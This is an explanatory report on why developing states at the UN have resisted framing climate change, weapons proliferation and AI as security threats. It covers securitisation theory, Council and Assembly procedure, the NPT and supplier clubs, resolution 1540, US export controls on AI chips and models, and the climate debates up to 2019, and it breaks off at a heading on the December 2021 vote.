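# How developing states have resisted framing technology risks as security threats

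## What does it mean to treat a technology risk as a security threat?

Since the 2000s, governments have presented climate change, cyber operations, biological risks and, most recently, artificial intelligence to the United Nations as threats to international security. Many developing states have objected. They have argued that the subject belongs under development or science, that the Security Council should not deal with it, or that the proposed controls would keep them from getting useful technology, though they have seldom denied the danger itself. "Developing states" here means the members of two overlapping diplomatic groups, the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, which together include most of the world's countries. These states do not all agree, and some small island countries have asked for the security treatment that larger developing states resist.

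In everyday speech, calling something a security threat adds emphasis. At the UN, it may also move the subject to the Security Council, the only body that can give orders to every government. So the dispute is as much about power as about wording, and following it takes a little theory and rather more knowledge of UN procedure.

### Securitisation

Scholars use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as an urgent threat that justifies exceptional measures, and having the relevant audience accept this. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, hence the name Copenhagen School. Other researchers in the 1990s wanted to extend the word "security" beyond military threats to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School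 distrusted this because, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts, it feared that the word would put the state at the centre of each new field and license excessive responses outside ordinary legal limits.

Securitisation theorists ask how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue, rather than which dangers really are security issues. They borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin, meaning an utterance that performs an action, as when a couple says "I do". A speaker with authority, usually a government or a minister, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survival faces destruction. The threatened object is often the state, but it may be an economy, a national identity or the climate. The speaker asks for measures that the normal rules would not allow, and an audience accepts or refuses. Until the audience accepts, the declaration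 is only an attempt, which the theorists call a "securitising move".

Suppose that cheap crop-spraying drones have spread to farms everywhere. A rich country, Norland, tells the Security Council that a terrorist could fill one with nerve agent and kill thousands of people in a city. It asks the Council to order all states to license every drone sale, and to cut off exports to any country without a licensing office. Norland is the speaker, the city's people are the threatened object, and the other Council members are the audience. The order is the exceptional measure, because states would normally negotiate such rules in a treaty that each of them could decline to join. Norland's attempt to frame the drones as a security threat succeeds if the Council adopts the order, and fails if the members suggest that it talk to the civil aviation agency instead, however dangerous the drones may be.

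The size of a danger does not determine whether governments treat it as a security threat. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments have since 2001 used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

Critics have complained most about the audience, because it is unclear who has to accept the claim and how an observer would know that they had. In the 1998 book, the argument needed only to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, note that Wæver admitted the term "audience" needed a better definition. Mark Salter later divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific ones, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separated moral support from a formal mandate. For example,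 in 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq and colleagues advise looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act.

That advice suits the UN, where the enabling audience has a membership list and its votes are on record. But the governments that grant a mandate can differ from those that must carry it out. In the drone case, 15 governments could give Norland its mandate, while the other 178 UN members, which had no vote, would have to set up and staff the licensing offices. A formal mandate from the 15 does not secure much effort from the others.

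The other long-running criticism is that the theory takes Western politics for granted. Wilkinson (2007) applied it to the overthrow of Kyrgyzstan's government in March 2005 and concluded that it gave a simplified, Westernised account that ignored local conditions. Mona Kanwal Sheikh linked the two criticisms in a remark reported in DIIS's *Taking securitization theory beyond its power-critique*, suggesting that the audience may itself be one of the theory's most "western" features. Defenders have responded by applying the theory in other settings. Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, applied it to non-democratic states and argued that rulers there also invoke security to protect their legitimacy, so the same logic holds across different settings. Wilkinson, among others, disputes that there is one logic. Wæver and Greenwood, in *Copenhagen-Cairo on a Roundtrip*,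 describe a collaboration with Egyptian institutes, begun in 2010, that used the theory during and after the Arab Spring. Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit made the most severe version of the criticism, calling the theory racist. Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, replied that their case rested on citation errors, guilt by association and a confusion between what the theory does not do and what it cannot do.

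The Western-politics criticism is somewhat weaker for UN diplomacy, since every government there speaks under the same procedure. Part of it still applies, because the theory contrasts emergency with a normal politics of open debate and bargaining, and many developing states do not consider the normal arrangement fair to begin with. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), foreign ministers complained of inequitable structures in the trading, financial, monetary and technological systems. A government that holds this view may see a security claim as one more step in a long history of exclusion, and the 1998 model has no obvious way to account for that history.

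The Copenhagen School generally preferred not to treat issues as security threats, and some critics object to that preference. Michael Albert, among others, has suggested that the climate crisis is grave enough to be treated as a security threat, because governments would not otherwise mobilise the resources to address it. Several small island states have argued much the same.

Security measures do not have to look exceptional. Balzacq and colleagues cite Tugba Basaran's work on the waiting zones inside airports, which governments set up through ordinary law. Export licences are ordinary too. Some of the security measures with the greatest consequences for developing states have taken this form, with no emergency resolution and no audience that included those states.

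### Who can decide what at the UN

The Security Council determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can make recommendations, impose sanctions or other measures short of force under Article 41, or turn to force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions. Because the Charter does not define "threat to the peace", the Council largely decides for itself what counts as one. An Article 39 finding is close to a textbook case of securitisation, because the audience, here the Council, votes that a threat exists and thereby makes new powers available.

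Most Council discussions stop well short of that point. Members make speeches, and perhaps the Council's president issues a statement. But a state that worries about Article 39 has reason to object early, because each debate makes it a little more natural to treat the subject as the Council's business. The state cannot rely on a friendly permanent member to veto the debate, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes and any nine members can put a topic on the agenda.

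| Body | Members | How it decides | What its decisions can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanently, plus ten that the Assembly elects for two years | Nine votes in favour and, except on procedure, no permanent member against | Bind all UN members |
| General Assembly | All 193 | One state, one vote; two thirds for recommendations on peace and security, a simple majority for most other matters | Recommend; bind only on internal matters such as the UN budget |
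| First Committee of the Assembly | All 193 | Simple majority | Send draft resolutions on disarmament and international security to the full Assembly |
| Economic and Social Council | 54, which the Assembly elects for three years | Simple majority | Recommend on economic, social and health matters; coordinate UN agencies |

Moving a subject from one row of this table to another changes who has a say. In the Security Council, 178 states have no vote. They may speak if invited, usually after the members have spoken and often after they have settled the text. Africa has 54 UN members, three elected seats and no permanent one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the G77 in January 2024 that the Council's make-up does not reflect today's world, according to Global Issues' *Guterres urges G-77 and China to drive momentum for global governance reform* (2024). Ministers of the L69, a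 group of developing states that campaigns for Council reform, have demanded greater representation for the Global South, according to St Vincent Times' *SVG PM leads L69 meeting advocating for UNSC reform*.

Developing states have some power in the Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so seven members can block one by abstaining together. In 2026 seven of the ten elected members belong to the G77: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. These seven could block a resolution if they all agreed, which is far from certain, but they could not pass their own text over a permanent member's veto.

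In the General Assembly, by contrast, developing states have the majority. The G77's 134 votes exceed two thirds of the full membership, which is 129. The Economic and Social Council also favours developing regions, with 35 of its 54 seats going to Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. But neither body can compel states to act. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach, 2025), a study of G77 voting, describes most Assembly resolutions as soft law that shapes norms and can harden over time, especially when the Assembly convenes a conference that negotiates a binding treaty.

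International tax negotiations show how much the choice of forum can matter. For years richer states kept tax rules in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. In 2023 the African Group took the subject to the UN General Assembly and won a resolution, by 125 votes to 48, to start work on a binding UN framework. The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) reports that many Northern states felt they had lost control. Developing states tend to feel the same when a subject moves from the General Assembly to the Security Council.

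### The blocs, and how far they represent their members

The Group of 77 formed in 1964 at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, with 77 members. It has kept the name but now has 134 members. Bernama reported that Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, said they have more than 80% of the world's population when Uruguay took over the group's chairmanship for 2026. The group mainly negotiates on economic questions. It usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China" because, as Draguljić and Anspach explain, neither Beijing nor the other members consider China formally part of the coalition, although the group's website lists it as a member and it pays contributions. China can thus show solidarity without taking on the group's positions.

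The Non-Aligned Movement grew out of the 1955 Bandung Conference of 29 mostly new African and Asian states that wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs. It has about 120 members, most of them also in the G77, and it coordinates positions on disarmament and security, so its statements appear more often in the First Committee. Brazil and China are only observers. The movement's foreign ministers last set out a common position in its *Kampala Declaration* (2025), after meeting in Uganda that October.

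Small island developing states belong to both groups and also have groups of their own. The largest, the Alliance of Small Island States, was formed in 1990 and has 39 members. Two of them, the Cook Islands and Niue, have no UN vote. Palau left the G77 in 2004 because it thought the Alliance served its environmental interests better.

Bloc statements are useful but limited evidence of what developing states think. The G77 decides by consensus, so a statement in its name is a text that no member in the room was willing to block. But many missions have only a handful of diplomats, who cannot attend everything, and the group takes no written submissions and keeps no minutes. In their Global Observatory article, Max-Otto Baumann and Anna Novoselova of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability estimate that 10 to 30 states do the group's work. Baumann and Novoselova (2026) add in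 *Powerful but dysfunctional?* that a few members dominate the process.

The group's voting record at first suggests more unity. On average, only about 10% of members break with the group's majority in a given year, usually small island states. Draguljić and Anspach scored each Assembly vote from 1965 to 2022 by how far the share of members voting yes was from one half, scaled so that an even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 100. If 90% of the group votes yes, the score is 80. Cohesion rose from its low point in the 1960s and has held roughly steady since the 1980s, even as the gap between rich and poor members widened.

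They then interviewed three former G77 officials and trusted their own figures less afterwards. More than 70% of Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, and states rarely press for one unless they expect to win. Proposals that would split the group tend to be dropped before a vote, so the voting record understates disagreement. The officials said the texts that do reach a vote are often watered down to avoid offending anyone. Three people from a single delegation are a small sample, but the selection effect they describe doesn't depend on their testimony.

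The same study found that Brazil, South Africa, India and China are less likely than other members to vote with the G77 majority, almost entirely because of their votes on two security subjects, arms control and nuclear weapons. After allowing for income, region and type of government, their odds of siding with the majority were roughly a sixth of other members' on arms control and a tenth on nuclear weapons. The study suggests that China and India may be protecting their nuclear status, in which case the pattern may not extend to newer technologies.

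Individual governments sometimes state positions that a bloc's joint text omits. In *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77 and China*, a September 2025 statement, the Maldivian official Naeem (2025) joined the consensus on that year's ministerial declaration but dissociated the Maldives from two paragraphs on the Chagos Archipelago, a disputed Indian Ocean territory, and regretted the weak language on debt. The usual wording of such declarations, "the Ministers reaffirmed", doesn't show these reservations. Developing states split openly over climate in December 2021, when the Security Council voted on a draft that treated climate change as a security risk. Niger had co-written the draft, and India voted against it. A bloc statement is therefore decent evidence of what its members will accept, but weaker evidence of what any one of them wants. Where a national statement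 or vote contradicts it, the national one should count for more.

### Frame, forum and remedy

The objections that developing states raise are easier to compare once they are sorted by target.

A *frame objection* is the claim that an issue is not, or not mainly, a security matter. A farming country might say that Norland's drones are agricultural machines and that safety inspectors should handle their risks. A *forum objection* is the claim that the wrong body, usually the Security Council, is discussing the issue. The same country could agree that drones pose a security risk but want the First Committee, where it has a vote, to handle them. A *remedy objection* is the claim that the proposed measures, such as sanctions or export controls, would harm or exclude developing states. The country might accept both the threat and the Council's role, but object that it has no licensing office,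 so the controls would in practice take drones away from its farmers.

Real statements tend to mix these objections. Brazil objected to both the frame and the forum when it warned the Council in 2023 against "securitising" AI. Sometimes a group shows its preference without objecting to anything. When the Group of 77 (2025) welcomed a new Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, it praised a platform under the General Assembly and spoke of harnessing AI for sustainable development, which shows that it prefers to discuss AI there and as a development issue. The objection to the remedy has the longest history in bloc texts. The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) repeats that unilateral sanctions and other coercive economic measures against developing countries do not help development. It also asks richer states for technology, financing and capacity-building, meaning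 the money, training and institutions a state needs to carry out a policy itself.

One way to tell the objections apart is to ask what change would satisfy the speaker. Moving the drone talks to the Assembly should satisfy a state that objects to the forum, and paying for licensing offices or dropping the export ban should satisfy one that objects to the remedy. Neither would satisfy a state that doesn't consider drones a security problem. This method can mislead, because governments also choose arguments for tactical reasons, and questioning a committee's mandate is politically easier than denying a danger in public. Later conduct is a better guide than the speech. If a state complained about the forum, got the forum it wanted and then opposed the same rules there, it was probably objecting to something else.

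## Why do developing states distrust controls on dual-use technology?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a vaccine plant can grow pathogens. Governments that sell such equipment restrict who may buy it, and developing states have mostly been the buyers. Their complaint about these controls comes largely from nuclear diplomacy, where most of them accepted limits in return for promises.

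### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose text is published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

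Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties also agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every party, including the five with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

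The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides a means of enforcing only some of its promises. Under Article III, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all nuclear material in the peaceful programmes of states without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not require such inspections in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. Article VI, which commits parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

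India was the sharpest critic of these terms. It abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the draft treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, and it has never joined. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives by a New Delhi defence institute, reports that Indian diplomats used the phrase "atomic apartheid" for an American proposal to sell other countries nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes while forbidding them to make their own.

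In private, India took some of its public objections to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) less seriously. Husain (1968), *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, a top-secret memo by India's disarmament negotiator, listed four public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses, and put inspectors only in countries without the bomb. Husain then told the government that the complaint about the nuclear powers' growing stockpiles was "purely tactical", and that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable. A committee of senior officials advised the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses while saying that they did not go far enough, so that no amendment could commit India to signing. IDSA concludes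 that national interest, including the wish to keep the option of building a bomb, drove the decision not to sign.

No likely change to the draft would have satisfied India in 1968, but that doesn't make its complaint false. Husain thought it "entirely justifiable" to press the nuclear powers on disarmament, and Article III sets unequal inspections. Developing states that joined the treaty and have no nuclear weapons to protect have continued to make the same complaint.

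Developing states gained a new reason to distrust controls on dual-use technology in May 2026, when a third NPT review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. The immediate obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). But the five nuclear powers had also together removed specific disarmament steps from the draft, leaving little more than a call for "constructive dialogue".

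### Clubs of suppliers

Article III of the NPT forbids parties to export specialised nuclear equipment to non-nuclear states unless IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting) apply to the material the equipment will process. The article does not list this equipment, so the exporting countries wrote a list through a group called the Zangger Committee. A paper the committee submitted to the 2023 NPT meeting, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2023), names 39 members. Only three of them, Argentina, China and South Africa, were on the Group of 77's membership list.

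In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has about four dozen members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has just over forty members, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods such as advanced electronics. The Australia Group plays a similar role for chemical and biological materials.

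These clubs are not treaty organisations and cannot make anyone sell or refuse to sell. Their members meet in private and agree by consensus on lists of goods and conditions of sale. Each government then writes the list into its own export law and decides on licence applications itself. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before selling the same item to the same customer. The buyer's government takes no part in any of these stages. Admitting a new member also requires consensus, so a single member can keep an applicant out, as China has done with India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

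Suppliers can refuse to sell nuclear technology to a state that complies fully with the NPT and opens every facility to the IAEA. In the *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned states in the treaty argued that full IAEA safeguards should be enough, and that any further restriction is inconsistent with the treaty's letter and spirit. The suppliers have a serious counterargument. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events, and a country that has learned to enrich uranium under inspection keeps that knowledge when it leaves.

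The same Non-Aligned statement contains a less expected demand, that all treaty members refuse nuclear technology to any state outside the NPT that does not accept full safeguards. India and Pakistan belong to the movement but not to the treaty, so they had no part in the statement and are among its targets. In a companion speech on the same day, the Non-Aligned Movement expressed deep concern that nuclear-weapon states were helping non-parties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had given India such help in 2008 by exempting it from the rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. India has since joined the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group.

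The developing states in the treaty object to supplier groups that add conditions to those already agreed and then waive them for a friendly state, not to export controls as such. India once denounced these groups but has since asked to join them.

### The Council as lawmaker

By 2003 there was an obvious gap in export-control clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a private network, which ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the group. No treaty dealt in detail with smugglers and terrorists. President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution in September 2003, and the five permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for about five months.

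The Council adopted it as resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains the Council's coercive powers, it ordered all states to do the following:

- give no support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
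- pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, transporting or using them;
- set up domestic controls over related materials, including accounting, physical security, border checks, export and trans-shipment licensing, and penalties for violations.

This was unusual because the order had no end date and concerned no particular country or conflict. It required 191 governments to adopt certain laws, as a treaty would, but none of them could refuse. The Council had done something similar once before, with resolution 1373 on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

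Six states, including South Africa and Mexico, asked for an open debate before the vote, and more than a quarter of the UN's members signed up to speak. Hardly anyone at that debate, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), disputed the danger of proliferation. The Philippines, speaking first, said that it had nothing to proliferate but would bear the same duties as countries that did, and that "those who are bound should be heard". Spain, a co-sponsor, said frankly that the Council was legislating for the entire international community.

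India objected to the Security Council both defining the rules on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction and policing them. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its ambassador asked. He noted that India had itself steered resolutions on the subject through the General Assembly by consensus. He added that the Council should not prescribe norms on export controls at all, because the controls had often denied technology to "responsible nations which play the game by the rules".

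Pakistan went further and contested the legal basis. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, accepted that the threat might be real but argued that it was not imminent and so was not a threat to peace under Article 39. He also argued that a body whose five permanent members keep nuclear weapons and hold vetoes was a poor overseer of non-proliferation, and that lists drawn up by closed clubs could not bind non-members. Both governments had a stake in the matter because they had nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Akram was also speaking months after Pakistan had broken up the Khan network.

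States with less to protect shared part of the concern. Peru wanted countries to be able to make such rules by treaty, on an equal footing. Algeria supported the aim but said that the UN Charter gives the Security Council no mandate to legislate for everyone. South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, pointed out that the draft contained no list of controlled items and that the materials in question are found in hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. In *S/PV.4950 (Resumption 1)*, the Council's record of the debate's continuation, one delegation warned that many states would need technical, material or logistical help to comply.

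The sponsors replied that there was no time to negotiate a treaty. Britain argued that nobody knew how long a treaty would take or whether it would succeed, and Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said "time is not on our side". The sponsors did amend the draft, adding a reference to disarmament, removing one to interdiction at China's request, and extending the life of the follow-up committee from six months to a maximum of two years. They did not confine Chapter VII to the first three paragraphs, as Brazil and Algeria had suggested, or open the committee to states outside the Council, as India wanted.

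Seven members of the Group of 77 sat on the Council that month: Algeria, Angola, Benin, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and the Philippines. Together they could have blocked the resolution by abstaining, but all of them voted for it. Pakistan's mission to the UN wrote in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that it supported the resolution because of three rounds of revision, but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks, found some suspicion about enforcement even among states that agreed with the resolution's aims.

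Twenty-two years on, the worst fears about coercion have not come true. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) describes work that is mostly outreach, training courses and voluntary action plans. The fear of a permanent apparatus was better founded, since the Council has extended the committee, originally set up for two years, until November 2032 (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2663*).

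By August 2025, 185 states had sent the 1540 Committee a first report and eight had not, but only two states sent additional information in the year under review. A first report describes a government's laws but does not show whether its customs officers can recognise a centrifuge part. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution, still records complaints of uneven capacities and limited access to technical assistance, particularly in developing countries. The committee's group of experts, which helps with that assistance, had six of its nine posts filled in March 2026. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, Russia insists on strict control, and the committee cannot act over a member's objection. The committee is due to finish a full review of the resolution's implementation by December 2027.

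### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

In 2021 China took the complaint about export controls to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses*. The resolution extends the Article IV language to materials, equipment and technology in general. It notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and holds that control arrangements should be transparent and open to all states. It urges members not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on which restrictions are undue. It does not define "undue" or oblige suppliers to grant licences.

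The UN General Assembly recorded 78 votes in favour, 53 against and 32 abstentions on 24 December 2021. Most of the opposition came from the United States, its European allies and other Western members of the supplier clubs, who saw the text as an attack on those clubs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Algeria, Ethiopia and several small island states. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa were not among them.

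The 78 votes in favour were a weak result for a text about the needs of developing countries. At least 58 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for it, since the 78 included Russia and Belarus, which are not members. The Non-Aligned Movement has used almost the same sentence about undue restrictions, so the split probably had less to do with the grievance than with the text's sponsor, China. Some of the states that withheld support belong to the export control groups, and others may not have wanted to side with China against the United States. China has also used its own export licensing to restrict gallium, germanium and rare earths.

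Still, the item has stayed on the agenda. The UN General Assembly (2022) adopted a follow-up resolution on 7 December 2022, and its First Committee (2024) took up a new draft in 2024. By October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted three adoptions.

### What the controls have achieved and what they cost

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on proliferation is impressive by historical standards, and the treaty provides the legal foundation for a safeguards system that constrains proliferation and makes peaceful trade possible.

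It is harder to say how much of this export controls achieved, because alliances, cost and the treaty pledge itself also held countries back. The evidence for controls comes mostly from individual cases. India's 1974 test showed what lightly supervised trade could lead to, and Khan's network bought where licensing was weak, which suggests that strict licensing elsewhere obstructed it. Singapore told the Council in 2004 that it had intercepted several shipments the previous year that could have been used to make chemical weapons or missiles. But South Africa pointed out in the same debate that no terrorist group applies for a licence under its own name. Stopping a sale to a front company depends on intelligence about the real customer, which suppliers share sparingly.

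The evidence of harm is no better. India's strongest example was its own reactors, which ran far below capacity in the late 2000s because most exporters would not sell it uranium. But suppliers intended that as a consequence of staying outside the NPT. As for the hospitals and laboratories that South Africa worried about, the blocs assert harm in their statements without counting refused licences or delayed projects. They could hardly do so, because the clubs keep their notices of refusal confidential. That secrecy also prevents suppliers from showing that they refuse few legitimate buyers, if that is the case.

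### Chips and models

The United States has also applied export controls to artificial intelligence, with far less consultation. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A January 2025 rule would have covered most of the world, exempting 18 allies and capping the number of chips that most other countries could buy. None of the 18 belonged to the Group of 77. In May 2025, before the caps took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

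Washington then applied export controls to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government cited security concerns.

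The department lifted the requirement in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports", an American legal term for releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

Buyers of AI models are exposed in a different way from buyers of nuclear technology. A reactor or a chip stays where it is after the supplier changes its mind, but a company in Lagos or São Paulo that ran its business on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight. That decision came from a single department of one government. Under the supplier clubs, a buyer can at least read the published lists, and under the NPT it can cite Article IV, but foreign users of American AI models have no equivalent promise. The order did not single out developing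 countries, however, because it also applied to French and Japanese users.

Pakistan had already proposed an alternative in the General Assembly's First Committee, in a speech that probably dates from October 2023 and dealt mainly with military AI. In *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, its mission in Geneva backed a joint statement by China on peaceful uses and asked that governments regulate dual-use material and technology within the UN, in "inclusive multilateral settings". Pakistan spent most of the speech asking for more regulation.

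## Why did developing states split over climate change in the Security Council?

In April 2007, three years after the vote on resolution 1540, Munir Akram again protested against the Security Council's reach. Britain, which held the presidency that month, had called the Council's first debate on whether climate change threatens peace. Akram, who chaired the G77 for Pakistan that year, wrote to object the day before the meeting. At the meeting, several G77 members told the Council that they wanted it to do more.

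Developing states had favorable terms under the climate treaties, which they could lose if the subject moved to the Security Council. Nearly every country belongs to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members decide by consensus. They agreed there on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, meaning that every country should act, but the rich ones, which have emitted the most, should go first and help the others pay. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries took on targets for cutting emissions.

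### The 2007 debate

In the Group of 77's *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007), Akram argued that the UN Charter assigns peace and security to the Security Council, and economic and social matters to the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. He complained of the Security Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on other bodies, noted that the climate treaties included no role for it, and hoped that the debate would not set a precedent. Cuba had sent a protest on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement four days earlier.

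*Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2007) summarises speeches by more than 50 delegations. Sudan, for the African Group, warned against moving a subject that concerned all members to a body where a few had the final say. Egypt's delegate said developed countries had caused the warming and were using the Council to shrug off their responsibility. India argued that developing countries' emissions did not remotely threaten peace, whereas emission targets would slow those countries' growth and make them less secure. China wanted a one-off meeting with no outcome document and no follow-up, and South Africa welcomed Britain's assurance that there would be none.

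The Pacific islands took the opposite view. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said that climate change was no less dangerous to small islands than guns and bombs were to large nations. It wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review, including what would happen to the sovereignty and legal rights of a country that lost its land, though it didn't expect the Council to join the treaty negotiations. Tuvalu described a "warming war" in which chimney stacks and exhaust pipes were the weapons, and asked for climate change to have a permanent place on the Council's agenda.

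Several other developing states took positions in between. Congo endorsed the G77's complaint but said the Council was well placed to sound the alarm, provided that others worked out the details. Namibia called climate change a matter of life or death and declined to question the meeting, though it wanted other organs to act. Ghana described herders with assault rifles confronting farmers, and thought the Council should evaluate such dangers from time to time. Island states also differed. Barbados, unlike Tuvalu, preferred to keep the climate convention as the main forum and proposed a special session of the Economic and Social Council. Even in 2007, the G77 letter reflected its members' views on the forum more accurately than their views on the danger.

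### What the islands obtained by 2019

The Pacific states next tried the General Assembly, where they could write the text themselves. Their draft of February 2009 called on the Security Council to consider and address the security threat from climate change (IISD, 2009). Four months later, the Assembly adopted much softer wording. In resolution 63/281, *Climate change and its possible security implications* (UN General Assembly, 2009), it invited "the relevant organs", within their respective mandates, to intensify their efforts on climate change, "including its possible security implications". It also reaffirmed that the UNFCCC was the key instrument for addressing climate change, asked the Secretary-General for a report, and cited both 2007 protest letters in a footnote.

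The islands still presented the General Assembly's resolution as a win over the Council. In *Island Nations Pass U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Climate Change and Security* (2009), the Permanent Mission of Nauru announced in the headline that the Security Council had been urged to address the risks of rising seas, although the Assembly's request did not name the Council. But opponents of the security frame did accept a weak version of it, once it came from a body in which they had a vote and kept climate policy under the climate treaties. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, and Carius (2009), in *Small Islands, Big Effect*, counted 101 states in support. No government, including India's and Egypt's, blocked the statement that the effects of climate change could have security implications.

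Germany brought the subject back to the Council in July 2011. Nauru's president, Marcus Stephen, spoke for the Pacific islands and asked for a UN special representative on climate and security. The Council did not create the post, but it agreed on a presidential statement, which is not binding and needs the consent of all 15 members. The members expressed concern that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to peace, and acknowledged that sustainable development was the responsibility of other UN bodies. Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa were all on the Council that year, so all five consented to this wording.

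In February 2013, when Britain and Pakistan held an informal meeting on the security dimensions of climate change, the G77 restated its formal objection to discussing the subject in the Security Council. Although Pakistan had signed the 2007 letter, it was now a co-host, and the group's chair was Fiji, a Pacific island state.

The Council did not hold another formal debate on the subject until July 2018, when speakers agreed that the threat was serious but disagreed about which body should address it (IISD, 2018). The Dominican Republic, itself an island state, convened the next debate in January 2019. Lindsay Getschel of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, asked the Council to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security, according to the United Nations. That wording is close to an Article 39 finding. According to UN News' *Climate change recognized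 as ‘threat multiplier’*, the members that objected thought the Council was intruding on the work of bodies responsible for development and the environment.

### The vote of December 2021

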